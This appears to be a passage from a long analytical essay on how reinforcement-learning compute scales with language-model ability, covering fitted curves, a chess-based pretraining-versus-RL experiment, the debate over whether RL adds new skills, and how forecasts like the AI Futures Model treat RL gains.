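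Meta's horizontal axis is also a problem because it counts steps, and later steps use more compute as answers get longer. In separate experiments on a Qwen model, the fitted AIME score rises by about 18 points per tenfold increase in steps, but by about 13 per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. If the same holds for Muse Spark, its line would stay straight when plotted against compute but would be about 30% less steep.

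### Two formulas and 150 more steps

Those Qwen experiments come from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an October study by a different team from the one behind the *IsoCompute Playbook*. To compare the S-curve and the straight line directly, they trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the results up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total compute.

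The maths run stayed closer to the straight line. The maths-and-code run saturated, and the S-curve followed its later scores better on the two maths benchmarks, on a planning benchmark and on average. The fitted values for the 2024 AIME show why only one of the two runs was a demanding test:

| Run | Straight line at step 350 | S-curve at step 350 | Ceiling of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 38% | 36% | 38% |
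| Maths and code | 55% | 46% | 46% |

For the maths run, the formulas' predictions differ by about two points on a 30-question exam, so a result closer to the straight line is weak evidence that the run was not approaching a ceiling. For the maths-and-code run, they differ by nine points, and the straight line was clearly wrong. That run had also improved faster, scoring 46% at step 200 against 33% for the maths run. It was further along its curve, which would explain why it reached the bend first.

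Both formulas predicted scores on coding and planning tests less accurately than maths scores, and single benchmarks were noisier than the average. Khatri and colleagues had tested their curve mainly on held-out problems from the training set, which are the easiest to predict. The estimated ceilings were also unreliable, and a ceiling fitted to a run that hasn't begun to flatten is close to a guess. From the same scores on a coding benchmark, Cheng and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 48.5% for the maths-and-code run when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38% when they measured it in steps.

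### Choosing among existing strategies

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why the RL curve has this shape. They propose that a language model answers by first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and that RL mostly changes the choice by making strategies that lead to correct answers more likely.

Let u be the probability that the model picks a strategy that works. In the theory, u grows at a rate proportional to [u(1 − u)]². One factor of u(1 − u) appears because RL learns only when some attempts succeed and others fail, and the other because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's parameters change. Growth is fastest at u = 0.5. It is about 8 times slower at 10%, when good strategies are rare, and at 90%, and more than 600 times slower at 99%, when the model nearly always chooses well.

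To check whether strategies shift, Cheng and colleagues had the original model and the maths-trained model each answer 240 questions 16 times, then used a language model to classify the strategy in each answer. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search every time. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to that question. Some of these strategies may be new, or the original model may use them too rarely to show up in 16 attempts.

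If RL mainly selects among strategies the pretrained model already has, the ceiling depends on what those strategies are and whether the training problems favour the ones a test needs. There is often a lot to select from. The original model solved 16% of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt, but 90% at least once in 1,024 attempts. Selection can also narrow what a model can do. On a set of 500 maths problems, maths training raised the share solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) from 91.4% to 93.4%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 97.8% to 96.6%. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made Muse Spark more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning, but 16 attempts may be too few to detect a loss of diversity.

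Cheng and colleagues prove that both formulas approximate their theory's curve over a limited range, usually to within a few percentage points. Neither is always better, so the theory doesn't settle which one to use. The proof also assumes a single training problem and a model that no longer improves at carrying out its strategies. The theory explains why an S-curve is plausible, but locating the bend requires measurements.

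### Environments without a scaling law

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, an October 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, suggests that a single scaling law is unlikely to hold for all RL. They trained small game-playing networks from scratch in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, and used no language models.

The average game score was a poor basis for prediction, so the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Two agents played the same game levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level counted as the winner. Within each game, the best Elo rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The fitted lines used runs of up to 10^17 operations. At 10^19 operations, a hundred times more, both agents were about 80 Elo points below the prediction, or about 11 percentage points in win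 rate. Some of that gap may come from settings that weren't quite the best at that scale, but a slight bend in the curve would also produce a shortfall in both games.

Part of the flattening in the language-model studies comes from measuring pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Elo has no upper limit, so it can keep rising as an agent wins more comparisons, even after the agent's score on a fixed test has nearly stopped changing.

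Craftax also had a stretch where the usual pattern reversed. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were getting worse at fighting enemies while they learned a more rewarding skill, getting into a dungeon. Swapping skills doesn't need a larger network, so the smaller one gained from the extra practice it got for the same compute. They therefore argue against scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments, because the shape of the curve depends on how the rewards and the learning interact. Such episodes may average out in language models trained on many tasks at once, as the mean scores in Cheng and colleagues' runs were steadier than the scores on individual benchmarks. But a law measured on competition maths might not carry over to long software projects.

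### How firm the flattening is

It is well established that the curve flattens in a single run, with one starting model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues observed this in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the *IsoCompute Playbook* reports it for models of similar size or smaller, and one of the two Qwen runs flattened within 350 steps. The level at which a run will flatten is much less certain, unless the run is already close to it.

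ScaleRL's runs are small by the standards of the leading companies. If RL took half of Epoch AI's estimated GPU-hours for Grok 4, it used about 1,200 times as many as the longest ScaleRL run, though on older chips. That run's 100,000 GPU-hours would cost around $200,000 at the estimate's price of about $2 per GPU-hour. ScaleRL therefore covers roughly the cheap early range that Amodei described. It confirms that a run on one small model can get most of its gains in that range, but it has no data on runs as large as Grok 4's.

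At that scale, the public evidence consists of company charts with smooth or straight lines, usually without absolute compute on the axis and with other improvements mixed in. The charts don't show a ceiling, which is expected because developers add harder problems, allow longer answers and change the pretrained model before a run goes flat. Whether the best achievable score flattens depends on how much each of those changes raises the ceiling. ScaleRL measured the effect of longer answers and larger batches at one model size, and Khatri and colleagues suggest studying pretraining compute, model size and training data next.

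## The chess experiment that varied pretraining and RL together

ScaleRL compared RL curves for two pretrained models, too few to show how the curve changes as pretraining grows. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) filled much of that gap in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They varied pretraining and RL compute together in small chess-playing models and fitted one formula to all the results. In that formula, RL has its own slope, which depends on the amount of pretraining, so the same increase in RL compute is worth a different multiple of pretraining compute for each base model. A developer who always divides the budget well between pretraining and RL still gets a single curve of score against total compute.

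### A small copy of the training pipeline

Varying both kinds of compute is too expensive with large language models, so Shen and colleagues rebuilt the usual stages of training in chess. Their models use only 81 different tokens and write each move as four of them. Training went as follows:

1. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in games that people had played on the website Lichess. The sweep covered ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and between 200 million and 52 billion tokens of games.
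2. In fine-tuning, the models learned to reason before moving. Shen and colleagues had a pretrained model propose several continuations from a puzzle position, strung them together as a chain of thought made only of chess moves, and added the best continuation as the answer. Each model imitated about 33,000 of these examples.
3. In RL, the models attempted about 62,000 puzzles, eight times for each puzzle in a batch. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the puzzle's only solution, and 0 otherwise.

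The RL stage used four of the model sizes: 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Shen and colleagues stopped each model's pretraining at several points and ran RL from there, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They tested the models on 1,480 separate puzzles in five levels of difficulty. They used only the third and fourth levels for the formula, because the stronger models came close to their limits on the easier ones.

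### The joint law

Most of the runs ended before they began to flatten, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each one instead of ScaleRL's S-curve. Each line gives a pass@1 score at a reference amount of RL compute, and the number of points that every tenfold increase in RL compute adds. They then predicted both numbers from the pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

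R is the score after RL, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the RL compute. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, set at 10^20 operations. When C_RL equals C_ref, the last term is zero, so f(L) is the score after 10^20 operations of RL. The function g is the slope, the points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute.

Pretraining loss predicts the score after RL very well. The rank correlation between them has a magnitude of 0.93 at 10^16 operations of RL and 0.99 at 10^20, where 1 would mean that one ordering determines the other. The fitted f is an exponential, f(L) = 0.031 + 130·e^(−12.85L), so after 10^20 operations of RL, a model with a loss of 0.55 scores about 14% and one with a loss of 0.45 scores about 43%.

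The slope is harder to predict. It correlates at 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The amount of pretraining data affected the slope more than model size did. Across several refits, ten times more tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, and ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

To check the law, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted the law to the rest and predicted the missing run. The typical error was 1.0 point when they used the model's measured pretraining loss and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss too. When they left out all the runs of the 680-million-parameter model, the error on those runs was 4.8 points. The law is much better at ranking base models than at predicting the course of a single RL run. Its errors are small compared with the differences between base models, but not compared with the gain from ten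 times more RL, which is only a few points. With a predicted loss, the law fitted the median run worse than a flat line at that run's own average.

Only the 20-million-parameter models ran long enough to show their ceilings. Shen and colleagues fitted an S-curve to each of those ten runs and found ceilings between 12% and 47%. Better-pretrained models had higher ceilings, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explains 90% of the variation. ScaleRL had already found a higher ceiling for a larger model of a different design, but these chess models all had the same size and design, so the difference comes from pretraining.

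### What the same RL is worth to different base models

The multiplier k^(b/a) is constant only if a and b, the slopes for pretraining and RL, are constants. In the joint law, b is g(N, T), which grows with pretraining. Suppose a is 10 and more pretraining raises b from 2.5 to 5. A hundredfold increase in RL compute then has the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by 100^0.25, or about 3.2, for the weaker base model and by 100^0.5, or 10, for the stronger one.

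The published coefficients make it possible to estimate the real multipliers in chess. Take a base model with a pretraining loss of 0.50:

1. The fits give it a score of about 17% after 10^18 operations of RL and 24% after 10^20.
2. To score 24% with only 10^18 operations of RL, a model would need a pretraining loss of about 0.47.
3. In Shen and colleagues' fit, the loss can't fall below about 0.412 however much compute goes into pretraining. If model size and data grow in the best proportion, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute closes about 44% of the remaining gap to that floor.
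4. Going from 0.50 to 0.47 therefore takes about 4.7 times more pretraining compute, which is the multiplier for the extra RL.

The table repeats this for two other base models. The last column gives a/b, the exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute.

| Pretraining loss | Score after 10^18 operations of RL | Score after 10^20 operations of RL | Multiplier for the hundredfold increase | Exchange rate |
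|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% | 14% | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 17% | 24% | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.45 | 32% | 43% | 23 | 1.5 |

The last row is very uncertain because the floor's error of about 0.009 alone allows a multiplier anywhere from 10 to 150. That error barely changes the first two rows, and the multiplier rises down the table in every case. For a model with a loss of 0.43, the loss needed to match the extra RL is almost exactly the floor, so practically no amount of pretraining would be enough.

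Each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the odds of solving a puzzle (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.3 in all three rows. In points, the gain per tenfold increase rises from 2.6 in the first row to 5.4 in the last, but points are harder to gain when a model solves only a tenth of the puzzles. The multiplier doesn't depend on the scale used for scores, so it must be rising because pretraining is approaching its floor, and matching the same improvement from RL takes more and more pretraining.

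If frontier language models are still far from the floor of their pretraining loss, their multiplier for RL may grow much more slowly than it does in chess.

### Dividing a budget

Shen and colleagues also worked out how much of a fixed compute budget should go to RL. They counted the usual 6 operations per parameter for every training token, plus 4 more for every token in RL, with 2 to generate it and 2 to run a reference copy of the model that limits how far training drifts.

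When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak base model gains too little to justify stopping pretraining early. The best share for RL grows with the budget, and for the 20-million-parameter model it rose from 5% to 32% across the measured runs.

The researchers then used the joint law to score recipes they had not run, covering 13 model sizes up to 2 billion parameters, 260 budgets, and about 400 ways of dividing each budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model did. Many splits near the best one score almost the same, so the exact share matters little, but the whole range of good splits shifts towards RL as budgets grow.

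With constant slopes, RL's best share would be b/(a + b) at every budget. A share of 20% corresponds to an exchange rate of 4, and a share of 28% to a rate of about 2.6. Ord's rate of 3 would give 25%, which is within that range, but chess models this small can't confirm a figure for o1.

These are shares of operations, not GPU time. At the rates reported for Thomson 1, 28% of the operations would take about 37% to 49% of the GPU time. Grok 4's even split of GPU time is therefore not far above the chess optimum, but the share Cursor used for its own training of Composer 2.5, up to 85%, is well above it.

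RL's best share of compute may not keep rising with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. In this model, pretraining always gets the most compute, and RL's best share first rises with the budget and then falls. The budgets Shen and colleagues tested may cover only the rising part. If the share later falls because RL runs reach their ceilings, Shen and colleagues' straight-line law would not predict it.

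### The case for a single curve

If developers split compute optimally between pretraining and RL, there is a good case for treating the two as one input. Each total compute budget has a best model size and a best split, and plotting the resulting score against the budget gives a single curve with no separate axis for RL. Shen and colleagues derived this curve from the joint law, and it closely matched the best results they had measured. A forecaster who expects developers to choose sensible splits could therefore extrapolate from total training compute alone.

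The forecaster doesn't need developers to get the split exactly right either. At Ord's exchange rate of 3, a developer who divides the budget evenly between pretraining and RL gets the same score as the best split would with 88% of the budget.

A very lopsided split wastes more compute. A developer who puts 1% of their compute into RL gets the score that the best split would reach with 55% of the total. Moving from 1% to the best share therefore gives a one-time gain equivalent to multiplying total compute by about 1.8. Developers were making that kind of move in late 2024 and 2025, so their scores in those years combine progress along the single curve with a jump onto it. A trend fitted to that period would be too steep for the years after it.

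With log-linear returns, the single curve is steeper than the curve for pretraining alone, so it supports using one input but not a constant multiplier for RL. The curve also covers only one measure of ability, pass@1 on chess puzzles, and the best split between pretraining and RL depends on the measure.

### Sixteen attempts instead of one

Measured by pass@16, which allows 16 attempts at each puzzle, the best way to divide the compute budget is almost the opposite. For the smallest of the four models, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL and slowly after that. For the larger models, it was nearly flat during RL, and in some runs it fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

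RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16. Suppose a model solves puzzle A in 30% of attempts and puzzle B in 1%, so its pass@1 is 15.5%. In 16 attempts it almost always solves A and solves B about 15% of the time, so its pass@16 is about 57%. Now suppose RL raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@16 falls to 50%. Pass@16 changes little when the model improves on puzzles it already solves fairly often, and depends heavily on those it hardly ever solves.

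Shen and colleagues could look for this effect directly, because in chess they can list every legal move and estimate how likely the model is to choose it. They did so for a 50-million-parameter model, averaging over 128 chains of thought for each puzzle. RL did three main things to the correct move:

- On easy puzzles, it mostly made a correct move that the model already favoured even more likely.
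- On harder puzzles, it sometimes took a correct move with a probability below 5% and brought it into the model's top three.
- Also on harder puzzles, it often strengthened the wrong move that the model had preferred from the start.

When a model becomes more confident in a wrong move, its 16 attempts are more likely to repeat it, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improves. RL also helped the models consider better candidate moves, but it did much less for their ability to look several moves ahead.

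Which measure matters depends on how people use the model. Pass@1 matters to someone who asks a question once and needs a reliable answer. When answers can be checked automatically, as with a computer program or a formal proof, a user can run many attempts and keep one that works, and so benefits more from the pretraining.

### Sharpening or discovery

These results bear on a dispute about whether RL only sharpens abilities a model already has or also adds new ones. If RL only sharpens abilities, the base model sets the ceiling, and the RL curve goes flat once the model reliably solves everything it could sometimes solve before. If RL can also add abilities, a longer run might raise the ceiling.

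Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The RL versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL version did. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could.

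A model that gets hundreds of attempts at a maths problem may reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved on a school maths test, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25. The RL models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the supposed limit, the base model's pass@256. So even if RL only sharpens, a run can improve a great deal before the base model limits it.

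Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to fine-tuning. They ran RL on a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining. Applying RL directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school maths. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Shen and colleagues' models were also fine-tuned, so their flat pass@16 fits this account. Yue and colleagues' maths results conflict with it, because those RL runs started directly from pretrained models and coverage still narrowed.

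The model's starting ability may explain more. Bansal and colleagues' early models solved as little as 2% of the problems in one attempt, so RL had many rare successes to make more frequent. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a single model. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, maths training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024, the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME, the same training lowered pass@1,024. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to produce either result, so a rise in pass@k doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a new strategy.

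Controlled experiments can test for new strategies more directly. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained versions of a small model to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. Each method suits one of two kinds of problem. After RL on harder problems, the models trained on one method stalled at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards), and neither developed the other method. The model trained on both reached at least 95%, because RL taught it which method to use for which problem.

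Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give the clearest evidence on the other side. They wrote puzzles in a programming language they had created, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining, and picked a family of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model failed in all 128 attempts. RL with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed and, after this warm-up, switched back to pass/fail. The model still solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, before its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. The new skill carried over to harder versions of similar tasks, but not to tasks that needed a quite different kind of solution.

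The plain reward failed because a model learns nothing from a problem that it fails on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding a few solutions from a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, the model trained on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, then continued with RL. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

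Longer training can help without a teacher, up to a point. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged RL widened the range of problems its model could solve. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from that method shrank after thousands of steps, and then the model stagnated or got worse.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A chess move with a probability of 3% is rare, but a model that makes eight attempts will try it at least once about 22% of the time, and RL can then turn it into the model's first choice. Shen and colleagues call this discovery, which is accurate for someone who uses the model once. Yue and colleagues would count the move as something the base model could already do. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) describe an intermediate case in *How Does RL Post-training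 Induce Skill Composition?*, which studies a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could solve problems with more numbers, and with arrangements of steps it hadn't seen in training, by reusing smaller steps it had mastered. They argue that pass@k misses this kind of progress.

On balance, ordinary pass/fail RL mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally, and the studies that went clearly beyond that limit changed the training as well as adding compute. So how much an RL run can improve a model depends both on the base model and on whether developers provide partial credit, easier intermediate problems or examples from a stronger model. Leading developers have good reason to use such methods, so their RL curves could keep rising long after a plain run on the same base model had flattened.

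### From chess to language models

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model. They pretrained a model of about 1 billion parameters on text with a heavy share of mathematics, and took 14 versions that had seen between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Each version then went through the same fine-tuning and RL on about 25,000 maths problems. As in the chess experiment, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

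This result is encouraging but covers much less than the chess experiment. It comes from only one model size, so it can't show how the best split between pretraining and RL changes with scale. The pretraining text was also unusually relevant to the RL tasks, which can matter a lot. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion maths-rich tokens to the pretraining of their 1-billion-parameter model substantially increased the gains from RL on competition problems, while pretraining a model four times the size on the original text did not. Pretraining on ten times more ordinary web text may therefore steepen a maths RL curve by less than Shen and colleagues' results suggest.

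Chess also makes clean scaling laws easier to find, because a program can check every move exactly, each puzzle has one solution, and the models need no knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues warn against using their coefficients as predictions for language models. A flaw in their setup may have affected the comparison between model sizes. The main experiments omitted an intended adjustment to how the models encode token positions in sequences longer than those in pretraining. Adding it improved scores after fine-tuning, especially for the smaller models.

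The largest gap is in scale. The RL runs used up to about 10^20 operations, roughly a million times fewer than the largest training runs of 2025. The law also assumes that returns to RL compute stay log-linear, which Shen and colleagues describe as a local approximation. When they tested the law on a larger model than any used to fit it, the error more than doubled, even though the model had less than four times as many parameters as the largest of those.

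## The AI Futures Model and forecasts built on effective compute

The chess results suggest that a single curve of ability against total compute works well when developers divide their compute sensibly. Many AI forecasters go further and convert every kind of improvement, including better algorithms, better data and RL, into a multiple of training compute. They then estimate when the total will be large enough for some milestone. If the conversion overstates how long RL's contribution will keep growing, the forecast dates will be too early.

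### Cotra's and Davidson's models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" set the pattern for forecasts built on effective compute, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025). Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train the human brain and used that as the requirement for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She also forecast algorithmic progress and converted it into effective compute. If the requirement were 10^32 operations, for example, a run of 10^28 operations with methods 100 times as efficient would count as 10^30, still 100 times too small. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

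Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop. It divides AI research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. This automation speeds up research, which raises software efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply training compute. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, so AI can do still more tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

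With Davidson's own settings, the model forecast 2040 as the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the median forecasts fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its own model in December 2025. It replaces the human brain with a measured trend, METR's time horizon on coding tasks. The main loop runs as follows:

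1. A company splits its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders.
2. Human and AI coders together produce coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Extra coders working in parallel bring diminishing returns, so ten times the labour counts as only about three times as much.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute combine into experiment throughput. Neither substitutes well for the other, so a company with plenty of coders still runs short of chips.
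4. Throughput multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, S, according to dS/dt = S^(1−β) × effort, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
6. Training compute multiplied by S gives effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do in the next round.

Under steady growth, the equation in step 5 implies that if research effort grows by a factor k each year, software efficiency grows by k^(1/β). With β = 2, a company has to quadruple its research effort every year to double its software efficiency every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same kind of equation but counts only experiment compute as research effort. In that model, a slowdown in compute delays progress through both smaller training runs and slower research.

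The model uses time horizon to set its target. Kokotajlo and colleagues convert METR's plot of time horizon against date into a plot against effective compute, then extend the line to the horizon they think the first milestone requires. That milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also needs research taste equal to that of the best human.

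The required horizon is a guess, and some settings put it above a century of human work. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, because they expect AI eventually to beat humans on tasks of any length. With Kokotajlo's other settings held fixed, switching to a plain exponential delays the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Using the doubling time of about four months seen since RL took off, a period of less than two years, brings the exponential forecast forward to 2030.

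### Where the gain from RL enters

The model has no separate quantity for RL compute and includes it in total training compute. It counts any further gain from RL as software efficiency, along with gains from better architectures and cleaner data.

One of the model's authors put the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude. OpenAI released the two models about 29 months apart, in March 2023 and August 2025, so the rate was about 1.65 orders of magnitude a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a lower rate of about 16x a year, based on its author's guess that training compute would grow 3.5x a year and better algorithms would multiply that by 4.5. Over 29 months, that comes to 2.9 orders of magnitude, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten.

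Ord's figures suggest that RL could account for two of the four orders of magnitude. In October 2025, he estimated that developers had already scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. At his exponent of one third, that increase is equivalent to 100 times more pretraining compute. Nearly all of this gain would enter the AI Futures Model as software efficiency, because total compute barely grew.

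The conversion is rough because Ord's exponent comes from a maths exam, while the four orders of magnitude describe general ability. If the RL slope were twice as steep, as Epoch AI thought possible, RL would account for all four orders, leaving no contribution from larger training runs or better data. In that case, at least one input to the conversion would have to be wrong.

Even a rough split matters for the forecast, because the next two orders of magnitude would require far more RL compute than the last two. They need another millionfold increase, which would take about ten years if RL compute grows only as fast as a budget rising 4x a year.

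The model's predictions also depend on how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024, when RL on verifiable rewards arrived. If part of that growth came from buying RL compute and tasks, a model fitted to it overestimates how productive researchers were. Redwood Research argues that companies can keep paying people to build RL environments, which makes that work more like buying chips than like finding a better algorithm, and that its effect isn't a clean multiplier on training compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that measures of software progress rely on average growth rates and do not cleanly capture accelerations such as the arrival of reasoning models.

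### Expensive methods from a low base

One reader of the December post argued that it left out a temporary acceleration. On this view, AI companies are scaling up methods that will soon become very expensive, and progress looks fast only because they started from almost nothing. Frontier progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, sped up in 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. The reader's best evidence was that this happened at least 18 months before they thought AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers, so AI speeding up its own development can't be the cause. That leaves RL, longer reasoning and expensive human-written data as candidates.

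The AI Futures Model is consistent with the objection about AI's own contribution, since at one author's median settings AI was speeding up software research by only about 1.1x at the time. Kokotajlo also largely shares the objection. In the same post, he calls RL scaling a "very plausible" explanation for the speed-up and says companies can't maintain the pace once RL makes up most of training compute. He also considers whether the acceleration is the start of the superexponential trend the model predicts for time horizons, but other benchmarks sped up too, and nobody expects those to be superexponential. He thought a slowdown within the next year or two was more likely than not.

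Redwood Research had reached a similar view in May 2025. It guessed that o3's RL run used about as much GPU time as GPT-4's pretraining, which left room for roughly 30 times more with the compute companies already had. It expected returns to RL to stay roughly log-linear for at least another two or three orders of magnitude, but thought progress might still slow once RL caught up with the available compute.

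The author replied to the reader that uncertainty about the present doubling time accounts for the problem. The author's median estimate was 5.5 months, longer than the recent trend of about four months, so the forecast already gave some weight to the possibility that the recent speed wouldn't last.

### Can a slower average stand in for a bend?

Ord's numbers allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. Of the 1.65 orders of magnitude of effective compute gained each year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, RL would supply about half, or 0.83. If RL compute later grows only 4x a year, RL supplies 0.2, and the total falls to about 1.03. If time horizon keeps the same relation to effective compute, a doubling time of 4 months lengthens to about 6.5 months.

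In one scenario, horizons double every 4 months for one more year and every 6.5 months after that. The table compares this scenario with constant doubling times of 5.5 months (the December median) and 4 months. Eight doublings would lengthen a 4-hour horizon to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

| Doublings still needed | Bent path | Constant 5.5 months | Constant 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
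| 4 | 18.5 months | 22 months | 16 months |
| 8 | 44.5 months | 44 months | 32 months |
| 16 | 96.5 months | 88 months | 64 months |

The slower constant rate gives almost exactly the right date for a target eight doublings away, so the reply holds for that target. But its date is 3.5 months too late for the near target and 8.5 months too early for the far one, and no other constant rate fits all three.

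Widening the range of doubling times around 5.5 months doesn't capture a slowdown caused by RL, because such a slowdown would affect every path at about the same time, while each simulation draws one doubling time and keeps it. Growth in the average of many such simulations even speeds up. If half of them double every 4 months and half every 8, the average horizon grows 36-fold in the first two years and 58-fold in the next two, because the faster simulations make up a growing share of the average.

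Unlike a constant-rate forecast, the AI Futures Model predicts slower progress when compute or staff grow more slowly, and faster progress as AI takes over research. A user can also make each doubling harder than the last, but this produces a gradual and permanent slowdown. None of these mechanisms depends on how much of the training budget goes to RL. Choosing a longer present doubling time, such as 5.5 months instead of 4, makes the forecast slower from the first day, when progress should still be fast according to the objection.

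New data make the difference larger. A forecaster who treats the doubling time as one unknown constant responds to another fast year by shortening the estimated doubling time and moving every date earlier. Someone who accepts the low-base argument already expected that fast year and has little reason to change the later dates. News about how much compute companies use for RL would change them, such as evidence that a company now uses half of its training compute for RL.

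### The 2026 revisions

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised the doubling time in this way in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon test that showed a faster trend, and results were available for newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

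The revision removed most of the allowance for a temporary speed-up. In the table, moving from 5.5 months to 4 brings the eight-doubling target forward by a year, to a year ahead of the bent path. The revision may still be right, because Kokotajlo had expected progress to start reverting towards its long-run average around the end of 2025, and the new measurements showed faster progress than that. But they can't establish that RL is still contributing as much as before, because OpenAI's pretraining also began improving much faster in early 2026 and could have hidden a slowdown in RL.

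In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more ways to set the target in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple form of the uplift method, Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2x, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and sets the threshold for the Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

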